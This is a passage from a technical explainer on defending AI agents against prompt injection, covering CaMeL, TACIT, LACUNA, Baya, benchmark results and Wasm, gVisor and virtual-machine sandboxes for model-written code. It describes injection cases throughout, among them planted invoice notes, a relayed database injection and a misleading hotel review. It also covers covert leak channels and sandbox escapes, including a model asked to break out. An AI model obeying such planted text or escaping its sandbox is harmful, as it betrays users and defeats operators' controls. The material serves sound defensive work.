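        f"Answer this note in one sentence: {inv['note']}",
        output_schema=str,
    )
    send_email(customer["email"], f"Invoice {inv['number']} is unpaid. {answer}")
```

The quarantined model may follow the planted instruction, but it can only return a different sentence. It can't add a second email or change the recipient, and the customer list isn't in its input.

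The tags matter if the privileged model writes a careless program. Suppose it passes all 400 invoices to the quarantined model as context for each answer. The planted note could then make that model copy other customers' details into its sentence. The company's policy might look like this in outline:

```python
def send_email_policy(recipient, body):
    if recipient in readers(body):
        return Allow()
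    return Deny("recipient may not read part of this message")
```

| Text in the email | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer based on one customer's note | That customer's invoice | The company and that customer |
| Answer based on all 400 invoices | Every customer's invoices | The company only |

The policy allows the first email and refuses the second, even though the attacker's address belongs to a real customer.

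The interpreter cannot trace which parts of the input the quarantined model used, so the tags on the answer cover all of it. The policy would therefore also block a harmless sentence written from all 400 invoices. The clerk would get an error, and the privileged model would have to write a narrower program.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the collection of injection attacks that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used to test guards, also measures whether an agent completes its ordinary tasks, which involve banking, travel, workplace chat and an office workspace. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on AgentDojo using GPT-4o.

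| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when nobody was attacking. Under attack, it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which the injections often diverted from its work. The comparison isn't exact, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its published figures.

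The sanitiser, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, is a model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent sees it. It matched CaMeL's security here while reducing task completion much less. But the sanitiser has to recognise each attack, and they describe the benchmark's attacks as weak. CaMeL's protection against new tool calls doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it should also hold against untried ones, provided that the interpreter works correctly.

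*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an outside test of CaMeL, using adapted code, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. The paper's own defence completed 59. Results also vary widely with the model that writes the program. In figures that Odersky and colleagues reproduce from the CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

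CaMeL also takes a lot of work to build, according to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, because it needs a custom Python interpreter and policies for each area of use. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. But the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one, as Willison notes, and could run on the user's own machine so that private data never reaches the privileged model's provider.

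Planning takes more output tokens when the program must handle many situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. On 17 tasks, the planning model wrote about three times as many output tokens as all the calls to the quarantined model combined, because each plan had to cover every state the screen might be in.

### Leaks around the tags

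*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs about a simplified agent that reads private notes and can send public email. In this agent, CaMeL-style tags keep private text from reaching the email function, whatever the quarantined model outputs. Without the tags, that output can include text from the notes, which the program then emails.

The proofs also show that refused requests reveal the notes if an attacker can see the requests' arguments. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A company that logs refused emails should therefore keep their text out of any log or error message that outsiders can read.

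The protection can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one CaMeL agent to query a database and another to send messages. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but included a summary of them in its written instructions to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated all of the instructions as a trusted request, including the text planted in the database, and added an email that nobody had asked for.

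Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution is to send trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with the tags still attached to the data. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Although 0.2% is small, an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. The tests used CaMeL without data policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' actions.

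### The case against Python

Tags and policies can still miss information that escapes through a program's behaviour. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that makes one harmless request for each unit of a secret number. Anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though no request contains it. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit, and the time a program takes can also leak information.

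Tallam and Miller think Python makes data flows harder to find. A variable can hold a number on one line and a list on the next, an error almost anywhere can change which code runs next, and Python's reflection features let code inspect objects and look up their attributes as it runs. A tool that reads the program before it runs therefore cannot always work out where the data will go.

Tallam and Miller propose replacing CaMeL's Python with a small language made for security, but they do not build it. The language would have loops with a fixed limit, simple conditions and ordinary function calls, with no reflection. Its types would include the tags, so a compiler could check the flow of data before the program ran. Researchers could then try to prove that secret inputs affect public outputs only through approved channels.

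Part of the criticism applies more to Python in general than to CaMeL, whose subset of Python already excludes many troublesome features, including functions defined by the program. The complaints about changing types and errors are stronger. A drawback of the proposal is that models know Python well but would have to learn the new language from the prompt, as with any restricted language.

Some checks are possible even in CaMeL's Python. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, turn the privileged model's program into a diagram of its possible steps, then use a model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram. They write the rules in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. For the invoice agent, a rule might be:

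```text
A[ not send_email  U  clerk_approval ]
```

`A` means "on every path" and `U` means "until", so the rule requires the clerk's approval before any email. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as an example and the privileged model repairs the program. Both the check and the repair happen before the first tool call. CaMeL's own policies would catch the missing approval only when the program tried to send an email, after it had done the earlier work.

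The checker doesn't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for any number and may reject some safe programs. It also can't determine which addresses the database will return. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's runtime checks.

### Using Scala's types

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, has the agent write Scala 3, an existing language with a much stronger compiler. Scala 3 is statically typed, so the compiler works out the type of every value before the program runs. An experimental feature called capture checking adds to each type a list of the capabilities the value can use, such as an open file or a network connection. These are capabilities in the usual sense, unlike CaMeL's tags.

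TACIT wraps private data in a container called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the contents only by passing a function to the container's `map` method:

```scala
val notes: Classified[String] = readClassified("notes.txt")

notes.map(text => text.toUpperCase)             // accepted
notes.map(text => { log.write(text); text })    // rejected
```

Here `log` is a file that the program may write to. `map` requires a function of type `String -> String`, which takes text, returns text and uses no capabilities. The function on the last line uses `log`, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{log} String`. The types don't match, so the program never starts.

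The compiler proves that a function passed to `map` cannot write the notes to a file, send them over a network or print them, whatever they contain. The result stays inside a `Classified` container. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the text but the agent's model receives only asterisks. The agent can also have a separate trusted model summarise the contents, and the summary stays in a `Classified` container too.

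The proof holds only if the compiler, TACIT's library and the software that runs the program work correctly. It also requires Scala's safe mode, which bans reflection and other features that would let code bypass the type checks. It doesn't cover timing, the accuracy of the summary, or outside programs that the agent has permission to start. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for those programs.

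TACIT leaves the agent in an ordinary loop, where the model reads unclassified text and may follow an instruction in it. The types limit only what the resulting code can do. For the invoice agent, the developer would have to wrap the customer records, and the agent could then not put any part of them in an email, even a legitimate reminder. Sending reminders would require a trusted library function that accepts a wrapped message, checks that the recipient may read it, and then sends it. The developer would be writing much the same rule as in CaMeL's policy, but in the library function.

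To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections and added 11 requests that asked for secrets directly. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Claude revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. A wrapper that hides its contents almost guarantees that no secrets leak, so it is more informative that the agents could still work with the wrapped data. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, both higher than without the wrapper.

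Agents also did about as well on general tests when they wrote Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The compiler rejected fewer than 8% of the programs in every τ²-bench test, and the agents usually corrected these in one or two attempts.

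### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with TACIT, lets the model write parts of the agent's own program. A developer leaves a gap by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in English and `T` is the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes Scala code to fill it, and the compiler checks this code as if the developer had written it there. The code can contain further gaps, so an agent can divide a large job into smaller ones.

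The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model writes a line that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, then one that returns text where the program needs a number. Standard Python would change the balance before detecting the error. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance doesn't change. It then sends the compiler's message to the model for another attempt.

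LACUNA partly solves the problem of repeated emails when a program in Monty fails halfway and the model rewrites it. It would catch a missing function or a value of the wrong type before the program sent the first email. It couldn't prevent a failure caused by something that happens during the run, such as the mail server going down.

Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler on about 400 pieces of valid and invalid code, and it handled all of them correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of what DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the checking doesn't reduce accuracy, but they didn't run the same agent without it.

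LACUNA did worse than ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench. DeepSeek solved 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper calls these results "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points over 392 tasks. A weaker Gemini model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. On one group of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the Gemini model's code.

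Zhao and colleagues suspect that models are less proficient in Scala than in Python. That may be part of the explanation, but TACIT also used Scala and slightly improved the scores of different models on the same benchmark. LACUNA requires more of the model, which has to combine earlier messages, tool results and company rules in code that compiles.

Both systems have AgentDojo results for the two models used in CaMeL's published tests. Percentages are the share of tasks completed, and the last column is the number of successful attacks out of about 950.

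| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Chat | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
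| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

TACIT failed once, when the agent quoted a hotel review to the user. The review recommended a different hotel, so the benchmark counted the attack as a success, although the agent had booked the right hotel. LACUNA's failures are more serious in principle, because its types allow any use of a tool that the developer has made available at that point in the program. An attacker who influences the model can therefore still misuse a tool the task needs.

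### Programs for websites

CaMeL's privileged model can plan ahead because the effects of its tools are known in advance, but the effects of a web agent's actions usually aren't. A click at the same point on the screen may open a product on one page and buy it on another, and many buttons appear only after earlier clicks. Most web agents therefore process each page before choosing the next action, so the model's input for that choice includes any advertisements and customer reviews on the page.

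Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that web agents should normally write the whole program before running it. The program would call a trusted set of functions for each website, such as one that searches the catalogue and one that adds an item to the basket, instead of clicking. Text from the site could supply values and determine which branches the program takes, but it could not add a new action.

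Control-flow hijacking is an attack that makes an agent do something outside its task, similar to controlling the input of `eval`. Outcome manipulation changes the result of the task itself, for example by persuading an agent shopping for a watch to buy a replica. Fixing the program in advance prevents hijacking but only limits manipulation.

How much protection this gives depends on what the program may contain. If it can request instructions from another agent and run them, an attacker can hijack it as easily as before. Banning all model calls makes prompt injection ineffective, but the agent then cannot summarise a review. As a compromise, Piet and colleagues let the program call a quarantined model that has no tools and returns data in a declared form. They also ban `eval` and `exec`, which would allow data to be run as code.

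To estimate how many tasks suit this approach, six annotators sorted the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built from simulated websites. They judged that an agent could do 81% of the tasks with a fixed program and no model calls, that it could do the other 19% by adding calls to a quarantined model, and that none required a new plan partway through. The estimate did not involve testing an agent, and it assumes that every website offers a complete set of functions. WebArena's discussion forum has enough functions for only a third of the forum tasks.

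### Baya

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, called Baya. They first prepared the functions for four WebArena sites by hand, using each site's programming interface where possible and automated browser actions for the rest. For each task, a coding agent with no access to the live site searches the list of functions, writes a Python program and tests it against simulated replies. A separate process then runs the program.

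If the program fails, the coding agent can revise it up to three times. An error message could carry an attacker's text back to the agent, so Baya passes on only messages that the trusted functions generate, such as one reporting a missing field. A function that repeated a customer's review in its error message would break this protection.

Across 581 tasks and three models, Baya completed 77.8% on average. An agent that chose its actions one at a time completed 66.7% with the same functions plus a browser, and 55.1% with only a browser. Much of Baya's lead came from the forum tasks. On the other three sites combined, Baya clearly beat the step-by-step agent that had both the functions and a browser only when both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two were about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash (76.6% for Baya and 77.1% for the step-by-step agent), and Baya was behind with GPT-5.6 Luna (70.5%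 to 76.4%).

Chow and colleagues had first used plans written in JSON. Each plan listed the functions to call, their arguments and their order, and a fixed program carried it out with a few operations for filtering, repeating and choosing between steps. They compared this design with the version that writes Python:

| Model | Format | GitLab | Shop | Shop administration | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
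| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | JSON | 83.1% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | 92.9% | 71.3% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | JSON | 70.8% | 55.6% | 48.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Python | 85.1% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | JSON | 65.6% | 44.4% | 39.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Python | 72.1% | 62.0% | 78.7% | 83.0% |

Python did better in every case, with especially large gains on the two shop sites, where tasks often require sorting through many pages of records. The JSON plans amounted to a small restricted language and had the usual limits of one. But the JSON version was also an earlier design and used about a seventh as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra work put into each Python program.

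Including that work, Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task on average, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the better-equipped step-by-step agent. A company that runs the same job every week could save the program and reuse it, avoiding most of this time and expense.

On WASP, a test of injection attacks against web agents, none of 84 attacks affected Baya's actions with any of three models. The two step-by-step agents began to follow an injection in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, which the paper reports as their attack success rates. Attackers achieved their final goal against these agents in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, where they succeeded 5.6% of the time. Baya's measured advantage in completed attacks is therefore small, although its design gives a better reason to expect the same result against new attacks.

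### When the steps depend on what the agent reads

None of these designs can set the program in advance for a request such as "read my emails and do whatever they ask". The request lets anyone who emails the user choose the actions, so no check can separate an attacker's instruction from a legitimate one. Piet and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their finding that no WebArena task needs a new plan probably understates the problem, because benchmark tasks have to be specific enough to grade.

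An agent can handle many requests of this kind if someone lists the likely cases. The clerk could ask the agent to send a copy of the invoice if a customer requests one in a note, and to add the customer to a call list if they dispute the amount. The program would have a branch for each case, and a quarantined model would choose between them. When a note fits neither case, the program can leave it for the clerk. Chow and colleagues similarly suggest that Baya could explain the problem to the user and write a new program from the user's reply.

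A fixed program also depends on good descriptions of what each tool returns. In Rai's tests of code actions, the weaker models' programs depended on these descriptions.

### Wrong answers from the quarantined model

The quarantined model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can influence its answers. Requiring those answers to follow a declared form gives limited protection. If the program asks whether a note disputes an invoice and allows only "yes" or "no", a customer can still avoid a reminder by writing a note that produces "yes". Piet and colleagues give a more worrying example of an agent that approves software changes after a model judges them valid.

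Free text is riskier. In the program that answers customers' notes, the planted instruction could make the quarantined model write that the company has cancelled the debt. The email would go to the right person and contain nothing private, so the policy would allow it.

Developers can reduce the damage by leaving the quarantined model as few decisions as possible. Amounts and addresses can come from the database, and ordinary code can do the filtering. In Baya, only 11 of 627 programs called a model while they ran. When the model does have to decide, a wrong answer may be no worse than a human reader's mistake, but an agent can repeat it hundreds of times before anyone notices.

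### Policies and approvals

Debenedetti and colleagues, quoted by Willison, acknowledge that CaMeL's users must write and maintain the policies that determine who may read each piece of data and which calls to allow. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about designs that rely on ordinary users to do it.

The invoice agent needs only a few rules, which a developer can write along with the tools. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent policies, and recommend keeping them in one place, in a language made for access rules. TACIT moves the work of writing policies into a library of about 1,000 lines of Scala that many agents can share, plus a few hundred lines for each new set of tools. Baya needs no data policies because it doesn't control data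 flows, but someone has to build and maintain the functions for every website.

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the system usually asks the user, which brings back the problem of tired approvers. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read open data freely, asking for a quick confirmation when they change something in the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company. Sending an email falls into the strictest group, so the clerk's 40 routine reminders would need the strongest approval.

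A policy based on who may read the data suits this job better. It would allow the 40 reminders because each contains only the recipient's own information, and the clerk would be asked only about exceptions. Much of the value of a precise policy comes from reducing the number of questions, because the clerk is more likely to read them when there are few.

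## WebAssembly and other isolation around the interpreter

Monty's lack of file access and CaMeL's policies protect a server only if their interpreters work correctly, as the April 2026 escape from Monty showed. Developers can limit the damage from such an escape by running the interpreter inside a second barrier that does not depend on it. This barrier can also contain a full Python interpreter, which is very hard to restrict from within.

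WebAssembly, or Wasm, is one such barrier. It is a portable instruction format that browsers have run for nearly a decade. A compiler turns a program from a language such as C or Rust into a Wasm module. A runtime then translates the module into the processor's own instructions and runs it. The host is the application that contains the runtime, in this case the agent framework.

### How Wasm confines a program

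This small module, in Wasm's text form, sends a reminder to customer 114:

```text
(module
  (import "host" "send_reminder"
    (func $remind (param i32) (result i32)))
  (memory 1 16)
  (func (export "run") (result i32)
    i32.const 114
    call $remind))
```

The `import` lines declare a function that the host must supply, which takes one whole number and returns another. The `memory` line sets the initial memory to one 64-kilobyte page, which can grow to 16 pages, or one megabyte. The host starts the program by calling `run`, which puts 114 on a stack of working values and then calls the imported function.

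The runtime checks the whole module before running any of it. The validator in WasmEdge, one Wasm runtime, checks the types of every function and the sequence of instructions in its body, according to CNCF TAG Security's *WasmEdge Security Self-assessment*. For this module, a validator would confirm that the stack holds a whole number when `call` needs one. If someone deleted the line with 114, the module would fail the check and never start.

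A module must also declare all its functions when it loads. WebAssembly's *Security* explains that calls can go only to declared functions, and jumps only to valid places within the same function. The program cannot read or change its compiled code, or overwrite the record of where each function should return. These rules block a common attack on C programs, where an attacker writes new machine code into memory and makes the program jump to it.

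Most of the program's data is in linear memory, a continuous block of bytes numbered from zero. The program's memory addresses are positions in this block, and the runtime makes sure that every access stays inside it. If the module above tried to read byte 5,000,000, it would trap, which stops the program immediately. The framework's own memory, including any passwords, is outside the block, so the program has no address for it.

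These checks do less to protect the module from bugs in its own code. An overflow can still overwrite neighbouring data within linear memory, so an attacker might exploit a bug in an interpreter compiled to Wasm and take control of it, though they would still be inside the module.

Wasm also has no instruction for making a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the *Security* documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, a module can act on the outside world only through interfaces that the host has linked to it. The example module can only send reminders. Monty follows the same principle for Python, but Wasm applies it to any program that can be compiled to Wasm.

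Modules that need files can use WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, a standard set of functions for files, clocks and similar services. Its file functions follow the capability model, much as Monty's do. Before the module starts, the host opens the directories it may use and passes the module references to them. If the host passes no directories, the module cannot open any files.

The host also needs to limit how long a module runs, because the module could loop forever. Wasmtime can do this with fuel, an allowance of operations. The runtime counts operations as the program runs and stops it when the allowance is used up.

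### One Python snippet, there and back

A compiler can turn a Rust program directly into Wasm. Python is harder because features such as `eval` require an interpreter at run time. Developers therefore usually compile the interpreter itself to Wasm and pass it the Python program as data.

Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, describes a small package that does this. It uses MicroPython, a lean version of Python made for microcontrollers, and runs it in Wasmtime. Suppose the invoice agent's model replies with this program:

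```python
owed = [1200, 300]
print(sum(owed))
```

The program would travel through Willison's package as follows:

1. The framework takes the program out of the reply as a string and passes it to `session.run`. Nothing has evaluated it yet.
2. Wasmtime has already loaded MicroPython, a 362-kilobyte module. The interpreter is waiting for a host function to return its next piece of code, and that function now returns the string.
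3. MicroPython evaluates the string with `eval`. The list `owed` and its total exist only as bytes in linear memory.
4. `print` sends the text "1500" out through the host's output function, and MicroPython calls another host function to report that it has finished.
5. `session.run` returns the text, and the framework sends it to the model as the tool's result.

The interpreter then keeps `owed` in memory while it waits for more code, so the model can use the list in its next program. This code can access only what the host has supplied to the module, unlike the text that Willison's 2023 calculator passed to `eval`.

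Willison had set out six requirements for a sandbox:

| Requirement | June 2026 build |
|---|---|
| Installs as an ordinary Python package, with no extra steps | Yes |
| Limits on memory and processor time | Wasmtime's memory limit, and fuel |
| Strict control of files | No access except through the host |
| Strict control of the network | No access except through the host |
| Can call chosen host functions | Yes, through 78 lines of added C |
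| Robust, supported and clearly documented | Not yet |

Willison set the default time limit to 20 million units of fuel, but he found the units hard to reason about and was not confident in the figure.

Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, wrote the C code. Willison, who is not a C programmer, had two models explain it and tested it heavily. He accepted the remaining risk because he reasoned that a fatal flaw could at worst make the Wasm program fail with an exception. A memory error in the C code might also produce a wrong answer without any exception, but the damage would stay in the module's linear memory. An attacker would gain little by corrupting the interpreter, since the model's program could already call every function the host had supplied. Corruption would matter more if several users shared one session.

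Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded. This is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because a stronger model or a patient human expert might still succeed. He released the package as an alpha, would not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk, and hoped that companies with professional security teams would build and publish their own.

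### Pyodide and its JavaScript host

MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library. Pyodide is CPython compiled to Wasm, with the full standard library and support for packages such as pandas. An agent could use Pyodide for the kind of table analysis that Monty cannot do.

The drawback is that Pyodide needs much more supporting software than the small module above. Its build tools also generate a layer of JavaScript that stands in for the operating system, for example by keeping an imitation file system in memory. The interpreter and this layer both run inside a JavaScript host, which can be a browser or, on a server, a program such as Node.js or Deno. Wasm still keeps the interpreter within its linear memory, but the JavaScript layer and the host determine what the Python code can do outside that memory.

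An early experiment shows that the host's settings are separate from the code in the sandbox. In *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno* (May 2023), Willison sent a Deno process a line of JSON containing the code `4 + 5`. Deno passed the code to Pyodide and returned the answer, 9, as JSON. Willison had started Deno with permission to read files, then noted that this allowed code running in Deno to read any file on the machine. Limiting the permission to the script and the folder that held Pyodide fixed this without changes to the Python code or the Wasm module.

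Many products instead add restrictions in Python, such as a list of modules the code may not import. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera, found that in seven products built on Pyodide, these restrictions did not match what the embedded interpreter could reach.

Wasm's memory checks still worked, but the finding means that a developer should plan for the model's code to reach the JavaScript host, and give that host as little access as possible. Node.js normally lets programs use files, the network and other processes, whereas Deno requires the developer to grant each kind of access. Tokarev and Pearl recommend process isolation and operating-system controls as a separate boundary.

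### ToolPro's single function

If a model writes in a language that compiles directly to Wasm, the module doesn't need to contain an interpreter. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a system that uses this approach for services that agents call over the internet. The model writes one Rust program for a whole job and submits it to the service, which runs it next to the data.

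The service first rewrites the program into a restricted form that allows ordinary loops and conditions but no threads, file access or networking of its own. It then compiles the program and runs it in Wasmtime. The module has a single way to reach the service:

```text
CALL(endpoint, arguments, effect)
```

The endpoint is an operation such as `send_email`, and the effect is either READ or WRITE. The host compares this label with the one the service has declared for the operation, so a program cannot pass `send_email` off as a READ. Every request goes through one function, where the host can log and check it.

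The labels also help when a program fails partway through. Rerunning the program in Monty or an ordinary interpreter could send the same emails twice. Suppose the invoice program crashes after sending 20 reminders. ToolPro has recorded those 20 WRITE calls and their results. It uses the error message to repair the program, then runs it again from the start. When the program repeats a recorded call, the host returns the saved result instead of sending another email. The 21st reminder isn't in the record, so the host sends it.

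This works only if the repaired program makes the completed calls in the same order with the same arguments. If the repair changes the wording of an email that has already gone out, ToolPro stops replaying and returns to ordinary calls, one at a time.

Writing and compiling a program takes time, so ToolPro estimates whether it is worth doing:

$$\Delta T = (N-1)(T_{\text{RTT}} + T_{\text{DEC}}) - T_{\text{BUILD}}$$

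Here $N$ is the number of calls, $T_{\text{RTT}}$ is the round-trip time of a request to the service, $T_{\text{DEC}}$ is the time the model takes to choose each call, and $T_{\text{BUILD}}$ is the time to write, compile and repair the program. ToolPro uses a program if $\Delta T$ is positive. In the researchers' tests, writing and compiling took about 13 seconds. If each of the invoice job's 81 calls took 0.3 seconds for the round trip and one second for the model to choose, a program would save 80 × 1.3 − 13, or 91 seconds.

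On three realistic jobs correcting customers' orders, ToolPro raised accuracy from 60% with step-by-step calls to 93% and cut the average time from 30.2 to 17.9 seconds. On a job that spanned two services, it raised accuracy from 20% to 80%. These figures are rough because they seem to come from only 15 runs across the first three jobs and five runs of the last.

The programming language also mattered. On one of the jobs, Rust programs were correct 80% of the time and Go programs were correct 40% of the time, partly because Go was harder to compile to Wasm in this setup. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time in Rust.

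Liu, Li and colleagues measured speed, traffic and accuracy but did not test ToolPro against attackers. The service's Rust compiler has to process the model's program before Wasm can confine it, so the compiler needs protection too. A program confined by Wasm can still misuse any operation that `CALL` permits.

### What each barrier shares with the host

Confined code always shares something with its host, whether a process, a kernel or just the hardware. To escape, an attacker has to find a flaw in that shared part.

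V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and Wasm in Google's Chrome browser, can divide one process into many **V8 isolates**, each with its own memory. Cloudflare runs customers' programs in isolates, and Carey notes that it runs the model-written code in Code Mode the same way.

Isolates let many customers' programs share a process. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that each machine hosts thousands of these programs, and that giving each one a separate process could easily multiply processor use by ten. But a flaw in V8 could expose the data of other customers in the same process, and Cloudflare acknowledges that V8's complexity gives it a larger attack surface than a virtual machine.

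Cloudflare therefore adds an outer sandbox around the whole process. Once the runtime has loaded, Linux blocks the process from accessing any files or the network, so it can communicate only with other local processes, which check its requests. A container can't normally be this strict, because it has to read the confined program from disk to start it. Cloudflare also separates more and less trusted customers into different processes.

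*Safe in the sandbox*, by Corry and Gupta, describes how Cloudflare also uses the processor to separate isolates, giving each one's memory one of about 12 hardware keys. If a bug makes one isolate read another's memory, the processor stops the read whenever their keys differ, which is about 92% of the time. V8 also stores most memory addresses in an isolate's data as offsets from the start of a fixed region, so even a corrupted offset points inside that region, much as in Wasm's linear memory.

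**Containers and system-call filters.** A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, networks and other processes, but they share a kernel with everything else on the machine. A system-call filter reduces the risk by rejecting requests to the kernel that the program should not need. gVisor's developers point out that the remaining requests still reach the host's kernel, where a single flaw could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They add that a filter has to be tailored to each program. This is difficult for an agent, because nobody knows in advance which Python packages the model will use or which system calls they will make.

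**gVisor** is an ordinary program that carries out Linux's system calls itself, so it differs from the system-call filters it is sometimes grouped with. Its developers call it an "application kernel". When confined code looks up its process number, for example, gVisor supplies it from its own table without involving the host's kernel. For some requests, such as reading a shared file, gVisor makes its own call to the host, but it never passes on the confined program's call. An attacker would therefore normally need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel to escape. Programs running under gVisor can't use any Linux feature that it has not rebuilt.

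A virtual machine runs a complete kernel on simulated hardware, managed by a program called a hypervisor. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but note that each one must reserve memory and start a full kernel. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated devices, which reduces this overhead and removes code an attacker could target. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the software that supports a virtual machine often has no sandbox of its own, so a flaw there, though rare, may give an attacker unrestricted access. gVisor competes with virtual machines, so its developers have a reason to stress this weakness, but they do not claim that either design is always safer.

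| Barrier | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Wasm module | The runtime and its process | Everything that process can access |
| V8 isolate | V8 and a process, often with other isolates | Other isolates' data, then whatever the process can access |
| Container with a filter | The host's kernel | The whole machine, including other containers |
| gVisor | gVisor, which makes a few calls to the host's kernel | gVisor's own limited access, then the machine if the kernel also has a flaw |
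| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, its device code and the hardware | The hypervisor's process, and possibly the whole machine |

The entries in the Wasm row depend heavily on where the developer puts the runtime. As with Monty, an attacker who exploits a flaw gains much less if the runtime has its own process, ideally one without access to passwords, files or the network.

Stronger barriers also have to be put in the right place. If a company put its entire invoice agent in a virtual machine, including the database password and the Python written by the model, that code could steal the password without escaping the virtual machine. It is safer to put only the interpreter inside the barrier, keep the framework and its passwords outside, and connect the two with a few functions.

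Developers can also put one barrier inside another. In February 2026, Willison compiled Monty to Wasm and called the result "a sandbox-in-a-sandbox". An attacker who exploited a memory error in this version of Monty would control a Wasm module but need a flaw in the Wasm runtime or in a host function to get further.

For the invoice job, which needs short programs and a few functions, Wasm or an isolate is probably enough. An agent that installs packages or runs other programs needs something closer to a complete operating system, so gVisor or a small virtual machine suits it better.

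### Recent flaws in the runtimes

A Wasm runtime can have flaws in the compiler that produces machine code, in the functions it offers to modules, or in how it manages resources. Wasmtime's 2026 advisories include all three.

The Bytecode Alliance, the group that develops Wasmtime, published 12 security advisories on one day in April 2026. That was three times as many as in all of 2025, according to the group's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). Two described critical flaws in Wasmtime's compilers that could let a module access memory outside its sandbox. Neither flaw affected the main compiler on Intel and AMD processors, the combination that most production systems have used.

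The other advisories concern less central parts of the runtime. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *Wasmtime WASI implementations are vulnerable to guest-controlled resource exhaustion* (2026) describes how a module could exhaust the host's resources through WASI functions, despite a limit on the module's own memory. RustSec's *RUSTSEC-2026-0269* (2026) records an escape from the permitted directories, with a severity score of 8.8. A host that gives a module no directories would probably not be exposed to it. Crichton (2026) announced another high-severity fix in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, without giving details in advance.

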